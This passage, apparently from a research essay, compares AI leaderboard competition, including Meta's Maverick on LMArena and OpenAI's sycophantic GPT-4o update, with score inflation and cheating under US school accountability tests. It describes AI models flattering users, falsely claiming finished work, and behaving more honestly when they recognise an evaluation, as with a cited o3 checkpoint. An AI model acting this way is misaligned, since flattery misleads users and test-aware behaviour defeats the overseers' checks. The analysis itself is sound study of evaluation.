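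This is evidence that competition on a leaderboard can shape a model, and that the resulting model need not reach users. Meta's announcement contains a possible reason for keeping the versions apart. The company writes that the hardest part of Maverick's later training was balancing image understanding, reasoning and conversation, and that too much training on example answers and preferences could lower accuracy in reasoning, coding and mathematics. The public version did fairly well on tests of that kind. In April 2025, Artificial Analysis placed it above Claude 3.7 Sonnet on its index of standard benchmarks. If one model can't easily win both kinds of contest, a company gains by entering a different model in each, as LeCun says Meta did. A company that must enter the same model everywhere has to compromise, because it can only go so far to please voters before its scores suffer on tests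 with answer keys.

### What Arena changed

In its reply to the audit, LMArena promised to mark retired models. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, the model's score would be labeled "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. Arena's newer policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, is stricter. Any score based on votes from before the release counts as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A model ranked before release must be identical to the released one, and Arena removes it from the leaderboard if the two differ. The newer policy also omits the sentence that let developers choose standing instructions for public models.

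Arena has not met the two main demands of Singh and colleagues, which were to limit the number of private variants, for example to three at a time, and to publish every score permanently. It still allows several variants without a stated maximum, lets a developer withdraw one during testing, and shares the results privately.

Requiring the ranked model to be identical to the public one makes the ranking less misleading, since people can use the model that earned the score. But it also gives developers that care about their rank a stronger reason to build what voters like into the product itself. Meta kept its talkative leaderboard version away from people who downloaded Maverick. Under the present rule, it would have had to release that version or accept the public version's rank.

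Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* also records a ranking of agents, launched in June 2026, that uses signs such as retries and expressions of disapproval alongside votes. In October, Arena added an Alignment Index, which tracks unauthorised actions, false attribution and false claims to have finished work. Such measures could reward honesty where votes don't, but they also need careful design. Until September 2026, Arena's steerability score counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to score, and one that got things right the first time earned nothing.

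### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025, one of a series of updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, calls the withdrawn model's answers "overly supportive but disingenuous" and says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

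OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. It reported that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, as well as flattering people.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and more recent data. One change added a reward signal for reinforcement learning, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give in ChatGPT. OpenAI already trained on a mixture of signals for things like correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. It believes that the changes together weakened its primary signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", but doesn't say what that signal was.

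An invented example shows how a modest change in the mixture can reverse what training rewards. Suppose that the primary signal gives a flattering answer 1 point less than a frank one, while user ratings give it 1.5 points more. If user ratings have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer's advantage is

1.5w − (1 − w) = 2.5w − 1.

The frank answer still scores 0.25 points higher at a weight of 0.3, but the two answers tie at 0.4, and the flattering answer scores 0.25 points higher at 0.5. A developer that tests its changes one at a time may not pass 0.4 until it combines them.

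Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the GPT-4o update, which ran the model on stored sets of requests, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version, based on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, although its published principles discourage it and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time.

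Before each release, OpenAI has experienced staff talk to the new model, and some of them said the GPT-4o update felt "slightly off". They were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Despite these vague concerns, OpenAI launched the update because its metrics were good and trial users had responded well. It now calls that the wrong decision.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and block releases over behavioural problems, such as those involving deception or personality, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and long-term satisfaction, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small changes and their known limitations.

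### Product feedback or a public benchmark?

GPT-4o meets the third condition, which Maverick mostly fails. The flattering version reached ChatGPT's users, 500 million a week by OpenAI's count, though it lasted only days. The first two conditions also seem to be met, if one accepts OpenAI's account. The company says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and the behaviour changed between two successive versions of one model. But OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and published no figures from its trials. It also did not report training a version without the new signal from thumbs ratings, which would show how much that signal contributed.

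The evidence is weakest for the fourth condition. OpenAI doesn't mention Arena or any other public ranking in either post. The new reward came from ChatGPT's users, and OpenAI based its decision to launch on its own trial. The company also expected the update to be fairly subtle and didn't announce it in advance, which would be odd if it were pursuing a high public score. On this evidence, the episode mainly fits the closest rival explanation, that feedback inside a product rewards agreement without any leaderboard.

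OpenAI was nevertheless competing on Arena with the same model. According to Singh and colleagues, a Gemini model took first place on November 14, 2024, a new version of GPT-4o replaced it on the 20th, and another Gemini model regained the lead a day later. Around the time of their audit, a version of GPT-4o ranked third, according to the news article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. LMArena's comparison with Cohere implies that OpenAI had privately tested roughly three to five models there since January. Scores from Arena, or from a benchmark built to imitate it, could have been among the "chat performance" results that looked good in April. OpenAI hasn't said whether they were, and none of this shows that a wish to rank well influenced the update.

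The GPT-4o case is relevant to public benchmarks mostly by analogy. Thumbs ratings and Arena votes both record what someone thinks of an answer soon after reading it, often before any advice in it has had consequences. Arena voters also favour answers that agree with the user, most strongly on moral and interpersonal matters, where flattery can do harm. A developer that gave these votes too much weight could plausibly repeat OpenAI's mistake. The analogy isn't exact, because Arena voters compare two anonymous answers while ChatGPT users usually rate one. Seeing a franker alternative might make flattery easier to notice.

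## Inflated scores and narrowed teaching under school accountability tests

Accountability tests are school tests whose results have consequences for schools, teachers or pupils. Because those consequences have varied, researchers can make comparisons that AI benchmarks don't allow. American researchers have studied these tests closely since the 1980s.

### How accountability testing works

The best-known example is the No Child Left Behind Act, which the US Congress passed in 2001. Each state had to test its pupils in reading and mathematics and report the share who reached a level called "proficient" (Ho and Polikoff, 2025, *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*). The target share rose over the years to 100% in 2014. A school had to reach it overall and for each sufficiently large group of pupils, such as those from low-income families, and a good result in one subject or group couldn't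 offset a bad one in another. Schools that kept missing the target first received a public label. Later they had to offer transfers and tutoring, and eventually the state could close them or take them over.

Exceptions made the targets much easier to meet. Ho and Polikoff give the example of a school with 100 pupils, 50 of them proficient, and a target of 75%. Under a rule called Safe Harbor, the school passed if the number of pupils below proficiency fell by a tenth, so it needed only five more proficient pupils. California's allowance for statistical error reduced that to two. In 2015 the law's successor, the Every Student Succeeds Act, limited sanctions mainly to the lowest-scoring 5% of schools and to high schools with low graduation rates.

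A test can contain only a small sample of what pupils are supposed to learn, and scores become inflated if teachers concentrate on that sample. Researchers check for inflation with an audit test, a second, low-stakes test of the same subject that teachers have little reason to prepare pupils for. In the United States, they usually use the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that is taken by a sample of pupils and produces no scores for individual pupils or schools. Each pupil answers only some of the questions, so the test can cover more of the subject.

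Pupils may try less hard on NAEP because nothing depends on their results. But *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) points out that this should have little effect on gains, because any lack of effort is probably similar from year to year.

### A district that changed its test

In the first detailed audit, *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) studied a large, poor urban district that had used one commercial multiple-choice test until 1986 and then switched to another. In 1990 they gave the old test again to 840 third-graders in 36 schools. The table shows the median school's score in grade equivalents, which express a score as a year and month of schooling. The national median for third-graders tested in spring is 3.7.

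| Subject | Old test, 1986 | New test, 1987 | New test, 1990 | Old test again, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.25 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Reading | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

In mathematics, scores dropped when the new test arrived, partly because its national norms were more recent and harder, but returned to their 1986 level within a few years. Scores on the old test, however, were about four months lower than in 1986. When the researchers updated the old test's norms to make the two tests comparable, the median school scored six months lower on the old test than on the new one. Five of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower, and one more than three years lower.

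Koretz and colleagues describe the evidence for reading as less consistent. Scores fell by four months on the old test too, but they barely recovered on the new one, and by 1990 the median school did about equally well on both.

Pupils might have done worse on the old test because it didn't count. To check, the researchers gave other pupils a parallel version of the district's current test, with different questions in the same format, a few weeks after the official one. Scores were within a month of the official results in every subject, so low effort is an unlikely explanation, although practice from the first sitting may have hidden a small effect. The result also suggests that teachers had prepared pupils for the kind of test rather than for particular questions. The equivalent check in AI is to compare a model's scores on public and private questions.

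For a third comparison, the researchers wrote a test with the same content as the district's test but a different format, including open-ended questions and questions with several right answers. Such questions are harder, so they adjusted the scoring using results from two other districts. Pupils still scored 15 percentile points lower in mathematics and 7 points lower in reading than on the district's test.

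*Source of Lake Wobegon* calls the evidence for score inflation less than abundant and complains that nobody has identified the district in this study or its tests. Koretz and colleagues had promised confidentiality, and another district had withdrawn weeks before testing because it feared political damage if people recognised it. The objection is fair, since nobody can check the figures against the district's records. Later studies used public data from whole states.

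### State gains against national gains

In the early 1990s, Kentucky began rewarding or penalising schools according to their gains in a new state testing programme. RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores* (1998), by Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron, examined how much of the improvement was real. Fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation in two years, while Kentucky's NAEP scores hardly changed. In mathematics, the state gains were roughly four times as large as the NAEP gains.

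*Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) reports a survey in which Kentucky teachers attributed the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills. But some improvement in reading did come later. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that fourth-graders' NAEP reading scores rose between 1994 and 1998, and that the rise held up when a researcher allowed for pupils whom schools had excluded from the test.

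Texas had such large gains on its own test that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". Klein and colleagues compared them with the state's gains on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the ethnic group, with the smallest gain among white pupils. On NAEP, white pupils gained 0.13 and pupils of colour 0.15. The gap between black and white pupils narrowed sharply on the state test but widened slightly on NAEP.

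The figures for white pupils show how researchers estimate inflation. If both tests measure the same subject equally well,

inflation = gain on the high-stakes test − gain on the audit test,

which gives 0.31 − 0.13 = 0.18 standard deviations, or about 58% of the gain on the state test. Put another way, the state test implied that the average white fourth-grader of 1998 would have ranked at the 62nd percentile of the 1994 group. According to NAEP, it was the 55th.

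The estimate depends on the choice of audit test. If Texas pupils had made real progress on topics in the state curriculum that NAEP doesn't cover, the subtraction would wrongly count that progress as inflation. But the Texas system may not have caused all of the NAEP gain. White fourth-graders across the country gained about 0.05 in the same period, so Texas gained only 0.08 more than the national trend.

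Klein and colleagues also tested about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. Pupils who did well on the state mathematics test also tended to do well on an open-ended mathematics test (correlation 0.46). But school averages on the two tests were almost uncorrelated (0.02), although school averages usually correlate more strongly than individual scores. Schools that did well on the open-ended test did tend to do well on two science tests. We would expect this pattern if some schools prepared pupils for the state test much more heavily than others, but the schools were not a representative sample and the researchers were reluctant to generalise from them.

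The gap between state tests and NAEP has persisted, although it seems to have become smaller. The most recent estimate comes from *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026), which compares 628 pairs of two-year trends between 2009 and 2024, leaving out the pandemic. It includes only cases in which the state kept its test and pass marks comparable. State scores improved by about 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP scores every two years. Two earlier studies, covering the 1990s and the years 2003 to 2005, found a difference of 0.08.

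These researchers don't attribute the difference between state test and NAEP results to a particular cause, because state tests also follow state curricula more closely than NAEP does. The difference was 0.056 from 2009 to 2011, under No Child Left Behind, and 0.052 from 2022 to 2024, when far fewer schools faced sanctions. If formal sanctions were the main cause, we would expect it to have fallen more. Publishing the results may put enough pressure on schools by itself, or much of the remaining difference may exist because the tests cover different material.

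### How teachers raise scores

The 2001 report *Toward a framework for validating gains under high-stakes conditions*, by Koretz, Daniel McCaffrey and Laura Hamilton, distinguishes seven ways teachers respond to a high-stakes test. Spending more time on teaching, working harder and teaching more effectively produce real learning. Cheating produces no real learning, and the other three responses may or may not produce some.

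*Reallocation* means moving time and effort to the material that the test emphasises, and *alignment* means matching the curriculum to the test or to the standards behind it. Both help pupils learn the material that gets more attention, but they inflate scores if the neglected material is also part of what the score is supposed to represent. For example, if a teacher drops statistics to spend more time on fractions, and the test contains many fractions and no statistics, pupils get better at fractions but their scores overstate how much mathematics they know.

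*Coaching* focuses on details of the test that matter little outside it, such as the wording of its questions. For example, pupils can learn to answer a multiple-choice algebra question by trying each option in the equation instead of solving it. A little coaching can make scores more accurate by keeping an unfamiliar format from confusing pupils. The closest practice in AI is benchmark-specific training.

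Chicago's records help show which of these responses produced the gains. From 1996–97, the city put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils met national norms in reading, and pupils in grades three, six and eight had to pass reading and mathematics tests to move up. *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob, 2002; journal version 2005) compared the results with earlier trends in Chicago and with other Midwestern cities that had no such policy. Scores on Chicago's test rose by about 0.35 standard deviations more in mathematics than in the other cities, and by 0.25 more in reading.

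Scores on a separate state test, with lower stakes, showed no comparable jump. Once Jacob allowed for earlier trends, the policy's estimated effect on them was slightly negative. But Chicago's schools had paid more attention to the state test than to the city's before 1995. If teachers then switched from preparing for the state test to preparing for the city's, the state scores would understate any real progress.

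On identical mathematics questions, pupils in 1998 scored 3.9 percentage points higher than earlier groups on basic skills such as computation, but only 1.7 points higher on estimation, data interpretation and problem-solving. Basic skills made up a larger part of the city's test than of the state's. This pattern looks like reallocation or alignment. Pupils did learn more computation, so whether to call the gain inflated depends on how broadly one interprets a mathematics score.

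In reading, pupils improved about equally on every type of question, but they gained 6.7 points on the last fifth of the test and 3.6 on the first. Jacob suggests they were concentrating for longer. More guessing could explain at most 10 to 15% of the gains.

Some schools also changed which pupils' scores counted. Chicago left the scores of many special education pupils out of its decisions, and the share of pupils in special education rose from 11.6% to 13.9% after the policy began. Removing weak pupils from the results can raise a school's average without any pupil learning more.

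### Teachers who cheat

Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, used the same city's records to look for teachers or administrators who had tampered with the test. They searched every pupil's answer to every question from 1993 to 2000 for two signs. The first was a class whose scores rose sharply one year and then rose very little, or fell, the next, since false gains don't last. The second was an improbable pattern of answers, such as many pupils giving the same block of answers, or a class getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong. The two signs were almost unrelated in ordinary classrooms but occurred together where cheating was likely.

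This method implies that serious cheating took place in at least 4 to 5% of elementary classrooms each year. The true figure is probably higher, because the method misses subtler forms such as giving pupils extra time. After the stakes rose in 1996, cheating increased sharply in low-achieving classrooms, which had the most to lose, but not in the others.

The city then retested more than 100 classrooms under supervision in spring 2002 so the researchers could test their method. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) reports that scores fell steeply in the classrooms the method had flagged for likely cheating, while classrooms not suspected of cheating kept their gains.

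Even so, Jacob and Levitt estimate that cheating explains only a very small part of Chicago's improvement, so most of the gap between the city and state tests must have come from responses that broke no rules. One form of the cheating, teaching pupils the exact questions in advance, closely resembles training a model on a benchmark's test items.

### What gets less teaching

When teachers spend more time on tested material, they usually spend less on something else, as Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model would predict. Wayne Au's *High-Stakes Testing and Curricular Control* (2007) reviewed 49 qualitative studies, most based on interviews and classroom observation. The most common finding was that teachers narrowed the curriculum to tested subjects. Many also broke knowledge into small pieces that resembled test questions, and spent more time lecturing. But in a minority of the studies,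 testing coincided with broader content, better-connected knowledge and more active work by pupils. Au concluded that the effect depends partly on how a test is designed. His method counted how often each theme appeared across studies, so it can't show how much teaching time changed or how typical the schools were.

Surveys and test scores support the main finding. Kentucky tested different subjects in different grades, and Koretz and Barron found that elementary teachers moved time for mathematics and science into the grades where those subjects were tested. This didn't necessarily reduce the total time spent on either subject, but teachers scheduled it around the test. In Chicago, Jacob found that gains in mathematics and reading were two to four times as large as those in science and social studies, which carried no stakes. Science and social studies scores still rose, so pupils didn't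 obviously know less about them than before, but they may have learned less than they would have if teachers had spread the additional effort evenly.

Teaching can also narrow within a subject. Lorrie Shepard, one of Koretz's co-authors on the 1991 study, looks back on research from the 1980s in *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing* (Issues in Science and Technology). She writes that when tests covered only simple skills, teachers didn't spend time on more demanding ones.

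Jennifer Jennings and Jonathan Bearak looked for the same effect in data on individual test questions from three states. In *"Teaching to the Test" in the NCLB Era* (2014), they show that state tests covered the same few standards year after year and never covered others. A small number of standards typically accounted for a large share of the points. Pupils did better on questions about standards that had carried more weight in earlier years, which suggests that teachers had noticed the pattern. But teachers may simply have spent more time on topics that they and the test writers both considered important, so the correlation doesn't prove that they were teaching to the test. Texas made the patterns easy to find because it published its questions after each round and wrote very similar ones the next year. Regularly updated AI benchmarks can be predictable in the same way.

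A pass mark also gives schools a reason to concentrate on particular pupils. The school in Ho and Polikoff's example needs two to five more pupils to pass, and the easiest way to get them is to help those just below the line. Ho and Polikoff list this practice, called triage, among the common side effects of accountability. Jacob found some sign of it in Chicago, where pupils who had previously scored between the 10th and 50th percentiles gained more than classmates above or below them. But the differences between schools were considerably larger, and the schools most at risk of probation gained the most. Schools seem to have responded mostly with schoolwide efforts, and less by choosing which pupils to help.

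### Evidence of real gains

Accountability has also raised achievement on tests that nobody had a reason to prepare for. *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob, 2011) compares states where the federal law introduced accountability with states that already had similar systems, where the law changed much less. By 2007, the law had raised fourth-graders' NAEP mathematics scores by about 0.23 standard deviations in the states where accountability was new. There was some evidence of gains in eighth-grade mathematics, particularly among low-achieving groups, but no evidence of gains in fourth-grade reading.

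Coaching for a state test is unlikely to explain gains on NAEP. However, the design assumes that the two groups of states would otherwise have followed similar paths relative to their earlier trends. The results are consistent with the audits, because an inflated gain can still be partly real. Klein and colleagues also found that Texas fourth-graders improved substantially more on NAEP mathematics than pupils nationally, although their gains on the state test were even larger.

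The Manhattan Institute, a think tank, took a more favourable view of the tests. It compared high-stakes and low-stakes results in two states and seven school districts and found that they were strongly correlated. In Florida, year-to-year gains were strongly correlated too. The institute concluded that a well-designed programme can encourage real learning. The correlations show that Florida's test was good at identifying which schools had improved more than others. They are weaker evidence about inflation, because they would be the same if the test had exaggerated every school's gain by the same amount.

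The most important question for pupils is whether accountability tests leave them better off years later. In *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (2016), David Deming and colleagues followed pupils from Texas high schools of the 1990s into adulthood. The state rated each school partly by the share of pupils who passed its exams, and it raised the required pass rates over time. The researchers could therefore compare year groups in the same school that faced different amounts of pressure.

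Pupils did better on the exams when their school risked the lowest rating. They were later more likely to attend college and complete a four-year degree, and they earned more at 25. The pressure on these schools evidently did more than inflate scores.

Schools that were safe from the lowest rating but had a chance of a higher one produced no such benefit overall, and their low-scoring pupils ended up with considerably less education and lower earnings. These schools tended to place more low-scoring pupils in special education, so their scores did not count towards the rating. A school that needed only a few more points could gain them through these exemptions, while a school trying to avoid the bottom rating usually had too many failing pupils to exempt and had to teach them.

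## Pupils' habits under accountability tests, and how far the comparison holds

Accountability tests changed what schools taught and which pupils they counted. They may also have changed the pupils, for example by making them anxious, less curious or quicker to guess. That would be the closest equivalent in schools to a change in a model's disposition.

### Motivation and self-esteem

In *A systematic review of the impact of summative assessment and tests*, Harlen and Deakin Crick (2002) looked for research on whether tests affect pupils' motivation to learn. They found 183 potentially relevant studies and judged that 19 addressed the question directly. Only three of the 19 were randomised trials, and many of the others relied on questionnaires, interviews or classroom observation.

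One of the studies that Harlen and Deakin Crick rated highly measured self-esteem in successive year groups of English primary pupils over eight years, starting two years before national tests began. Before the tests, self-esteem was unrelated to achievement in reading and mathematics. Afterwards there was a small correlation, so low achievers tended to have lower self-esteem than their classmates. But average self-esteem among the younger pupils fell only for the first four years, then recovered, and was highest in the last year group. Schools were also coping with a new curriculum and new management rules at the time, and Harlen and Deakin Crick accept that the study can't show that the tests caused the change.

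The evidence on anxiety is more consistent. In Northern Ireland, where an exam at 11 decided which secondary schools would take a child, researchers asked pupils to draw their experience of it, and only four of the 193 drawings were positive. Unlike that exam, accountability tests often have consequences only for the school, but the reviewers think the effect on pupils is hardly weaker.

A study that followed one group of children through primary school in the 1990s comes closer to describing a disposition. In the early years, the children took their teachers' comments on everyday work as help. Later they took the same kind of comment as a judgement, and became anxious about anything that exposed a weakness. Children care more about grades as they get older, but the reviewers don't think age explains the whole change. If they are right, the children had carried their attitude to tests into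 ordinary lessons.

The review also reports that, among low achievers, older pupils were more likely than younger ones to make little effort on standardised tests and to answer at random. These pupils had probably given up on the tests, so their guessing has a different cause from the strategic guessing that binary grading rewards.

### Attendance and conduct

Holbein and Ladd (2017), in *Accountability pressure*, isolated the effect of pressure better by using a regression discontinuity design. They compared North Carolina schools that narrowly missed their yearly target under No Child Left Behind with schools that narrowly met it. Such schools are nearly identical, so a difference between them the following year probably comes from the failing label and the threat of sanctions. Pupils in the schools that narrowly missed the target attended more reliably and were on time more often, but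 they also misbehaved more.

*Students in Struggling Schools More Likely to Attend, But Misbehave, Study Finds* (Sparks, 2015) gives figures from an earlier version of the research, which covered 2007 to 2012. In the year after a school missed its target, absences fell by 0.5 per pupil and late arrivals by 0.2. Suspensions rose by 16%, fights by 14% and major disruptions by 20%.

Attendance counted towards the target in elementary and middle schools but generally not in high schools, and it improved significantly only where it counted. Other conduct didn't count anywhere. Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts this pattern if work that counts and work that doesn't compete for teachers' time. It also suggests how neglect can make conduct worse, since children's behaviour may slip when adults pay less attention to it. Ladd's alternative explanation is that schools passed the pressure on to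 low-achieving pupils who were less able to withstand it.

However, the figures on misbehaviour come from school records. Schools decide when to suspend pupils, and a school under threat might punish more strictly or report more incidents. Some of the increases were also small in absolute terms. The 14% rise in fights, for example, was little more than one extra fight per school.

*Is Accountability Healthy for Students?* describes the findings on outcomes other than achievement as mixed, and cites one study in which fewer teenage girls took physical education after accountability began. A commentary in City Journal mentions a South Carolina study in which pressure improved both achievement and general school climate.

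### Enjoyment of learning

Reback, Rockoff and Schwartz (2014), in *Under Pressure*, studied the same federal law across the country. Each state set its own detailed rules, such as how many pupils a group needed before its results counted. In 2003, about 1% of schools in Iowa missed their targets, compared with 82% in Florida, and these differences had little to do with how much pupils knew. A school in danger of failing in one state would often have been safe in another, so the researchers could compare similar schools that faced different amounts of pressure.

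Reback and colleagues found that accountability pressure had positive or neutral effects on pupils' enjoyment of learning and on their achievement in reading, mathematics and science. The achievement tests were low-stakes ones that schools had no reason to prepare for. In the 2011 version of the paper, they also found no increase in pupils' anxiety about tests.

This is better causal evidence than most of the studies in the 2002 review, and it counts against the idea that pressure on schools generally harms pupils' interest in learning. But it compares schools under more pressure with schools under less. If the law had made every pupil in the country slightly more anxious, the comparison would not have shown it, just as comparing AI models would not reveal a habit they had all developed through competition. The pupils were also mostly fifth-graders in the law's first two years, before the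 targets became hard to meet.

In *What Do Test Scores Miss?* (2018), Kirabo Jackson estimated how much individual ninth-grade teachers in North Carolina changed their pupils' test scores, and how much they changed absences, suspensions, course grades and the chance of repeating the year. The two kinds of effect were only weakly related, so a teacher who raised scores might do little for behaviour, or the reverse. Teachers' effects on behaviour also predicted whether pupils finished high school better than their effects on test scores did.

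The weak relationship is partly reassuring, because it suggests that a school hiring teachers purely on their pupils' test results would not be selecting for bad behaviour. But its choice would take almost no account of how teachers affect behaviour, which matters a good deal.

### How people respond to a penalty for wrong answers

In exams for people, a common penalty on questions with five options is a quarter of a point for each wrong answer. A blind guess then gains nothing on average, since 1/5 − (4/5 × 1/4) = 0. A candidate who can rule out one option gains an average of 1/4 − (3/4 × 1/4), or one-sixteenth of a point, by guessing among the other four. Even a little knowledge therefore makes answering the better choice for a candidate who wants the highest expected score.

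People often skip test questions even when guessing would improve their score. *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* reports an experiment with practice questions from an American history exam. All the participants answered every question when there was no penalty for wrong answers. When wrong answers were penalized, women answered significantly fewer questions than men, although the two groups knew the material equally well and were equally confident. Attitudes to risk explained less than half of the gap. Participants who skipped questions did worse than others with the same knowledge.

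The most important evidence from a real exam comes from Chile, which stopped penalizing wrong answers on its national university admission test. Coffman and Klinowski (2020), in *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap*, found that this reduced a large gap between women and men in the number of questions they skipped. It also narrowed the gaps in scores, mainly among strong candidates. The rule changed nationwide at once, so there was no comparison group under the old rule, but the stakes were far higher than in any laboratory and the result agrees with the experiment.

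Iriberri and Rey-Biel (2021), in *Brave boys and play-it-safe girls*, used about 10,000 mathematics tests. A blank answer earned a reward on half of the questions and scored the same as an error on the other half. Girls left more blanks than boys when blanks earned a reward, and the extra blanks lowered their scores.

Penalties don't always put women at a disadvantage. Perrone and Funk (2016), in *Gender Differences in Academic Performance*, randomly varied which questions carried a penalty in a final exam taken by more than 500 Spanish economics students. Women outscored men on both sets of questions, and by more on the set with penalties. Cautious students answered differently from bold ones but didn't score worse overall, while able students did relatively better under the penalty. Penalties affected who answered in all these studies, but which students benefited varied.

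Other scoring rules can reveal knowledge that choosing a single answer does not show. In elimination testing, candidates mark the options they can rule out. *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* reports that this led to fewer blank answers than an ordinary penalty, though average grades were no higher. Petrova (2026), in *Women score higher than men on fluid intelligence tests*, describes research in which women outscored men when people could spread their answer over several options according to how sure they were, with money at stake. Like the Brier reward that Damani and colleagues used to train models, this rule rewards accurate confidence as well as right answers.

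People switch easily between answering everything and skipping some questions, and this is the important point for the comparison with AI. In the history experiment, one feature of the scoring accounted for the difference. In the Spanish exam and the mathematics tests, the same people faced both scoring rules in a single sitting. They remained cautious when guessing carried no penalty, but their caution affected their answers only when errors were penalized.

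### Whether exam habits leave the exam room

Nobody seems to have tested whether pupils who learn to answer every exam question become readier to bluff elsewhere. All the studies of guessing measured it within tests. Deming and colleagues followed Texas pupils for years after school, but measured degrees and earnings. The closest example is the English children who began to hear everyday comments as judgements, but they were still in a classroom with the teachers who were preparing them for the tests.

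Chile's reform would allow a fairly good test of whether exam habits carry over to other settings. Candidates after the change prepared for an exam that rewarded answering every question, while earlier candidates had reason to leave some blank. If the habits carry over, the later candidates should choose "don't know" less often in surveys at university, where nothing depends on the answer. A null result would also be informative, because people rarely prepare for a test more intensely than they do for an admission exam.

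Until someone does such a study, research on schools gives no real support to the idea that test-taking habits become general ones. People switch easily between scoring rules, which makes the idea somewhat less plausible in people. This doesn't settle the question for language models, which may not detect that the rule has changed.

### Matching the parts

In the obvious comparison, the model is the pupil, the developer is the teacher, and the benchmark is the high-stakes test. A held-out evaluation, whose questions the developer hasn't seen, corresponds to an audit test.

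The closest match in this comparison is between teachers and developers. Both know that someone will publish a score, and both can plan around it and choose what to work on. Most of the firm findings about schools concern these choices.

Pupils resemble models much less. A child's anxiety about a test depends on parents, classmates and what the child thinks a bad result will mean. A model has no parents or classmates, and its developer doesn't have to persuade it to care about a leaderboard, because training directly reinforces whatever the reward happens to favour.

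That training is also far more intensive than schooling. Harlen and Deakin Crick cite an estimate that the average English pupil took 105 tests between the ages of 4 and 18. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores every answer, and even the small models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained went through 1,000 steps. A small bias in the scoring could therefore affect a model more than a child. Friends and family also correct children who bluff, whereas the only corrections a model gets are those its developer builds into training.

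Pressure from any single test is probably weaker in AI than in schools, because developers can choose which benchmarks to report. A state decides which tests its schools must take and publishes the results, good or bad.

Held-out evaluations are often poor audits, because new questions in the same format can't show that a model has learned the format. An audit of disposition needs requests that look nothing like a test, and a measure of honesty or flattery that wasn't part of the benchmark's score.

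### Knowing that it is a test

Pupils know when they are taking an exam and can adjust how much they guess. Models can do the same under the open rubrics that Kalai and colleagues propose, which state the scoring rule. GPT-5-mini scored slightly below o4-mini on ordinary SimpleQA because it often abstained. When the question stated how answers would be scored, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate of the two because it guessed where it had previously abstained.

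Without a stated rule, a model has to infer the situation from how the request looks. Newer models increasingly recognise evaluations, and sometimes say so in their written reasoning. This makes them more like pupils, but the effect on users depends on the habit.

Suppose that a model takes a real test for a test with probability h, and mistakes ordinary use for a test with probability f. It bluffs at rate a when it thinks it is being tested and at rate b when it doesn't. If nothing else affects its behaviour, then

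bluffing in tests − bluffing in ordinary use = (h − f) × (a − b).

With h at 80% and f at 10%, take first a model that has learned to guess in exams, so that a is 60% and b is 20%. It bluffs 52% of the time on benchmarks but only 24% of the time with users. Recognition has mostly confined the habit to tests, and the benchmark makes the model look worse than it is. Now take an honesty evaluation, in which the model behaves better when it suspects a test, so that a is 5% and b is 30%. It bluffs in 10% of the evaluation's questions and 27.5% of the time with users. Here recognition hides the habit from the people checking for it. (All these figures are invented.)

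If a model couldn't tell a test from ordinary use, h would equal f, and a test would measure its ordinary behaviour correctly. When the scoring rewards guessing, such a model would be bad for users because it would guess just as much with them as it does in tests. A model that was better at recognising tests would carry less of this habit into ordinary use, but tests would measure its ordinary behaviour less accurately.

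The second case is plausible. Højmark and colleagues found that a late checkpoint of o3 broke a promise far less often when it believed the grader wanted honesty. Their experiment varied the model's beliefs about the grader but did not measure whether the model could recognize an evaluation by itself, so it shows only that such beliefs can affect behavior.

School audits have a milder version of this problem, because some pupils don't take a low-stakes test seriously. Akyol, Krishna and Wang estimate that this substantially lowers scores on PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, and that the organisers' correction removes only about half of the bias. But carelessness makes pupils look less able than they are, whereas a model that recognises an honesty test would look more honest than it is. That error is more dangerous. It would also distort comparisons over time if recognition keeps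 improving, while the effect of a steady lack of effort would cancel out.

### Copies, rejected versions and reach

Developers can make many versions of a model and keep the one that scores best. Schools can exempt weak pupils from a test, but they can't choose among versions of the same pupil. Selection for any trait associated with high scores is therefore potentially much stronger in AI than in schools.

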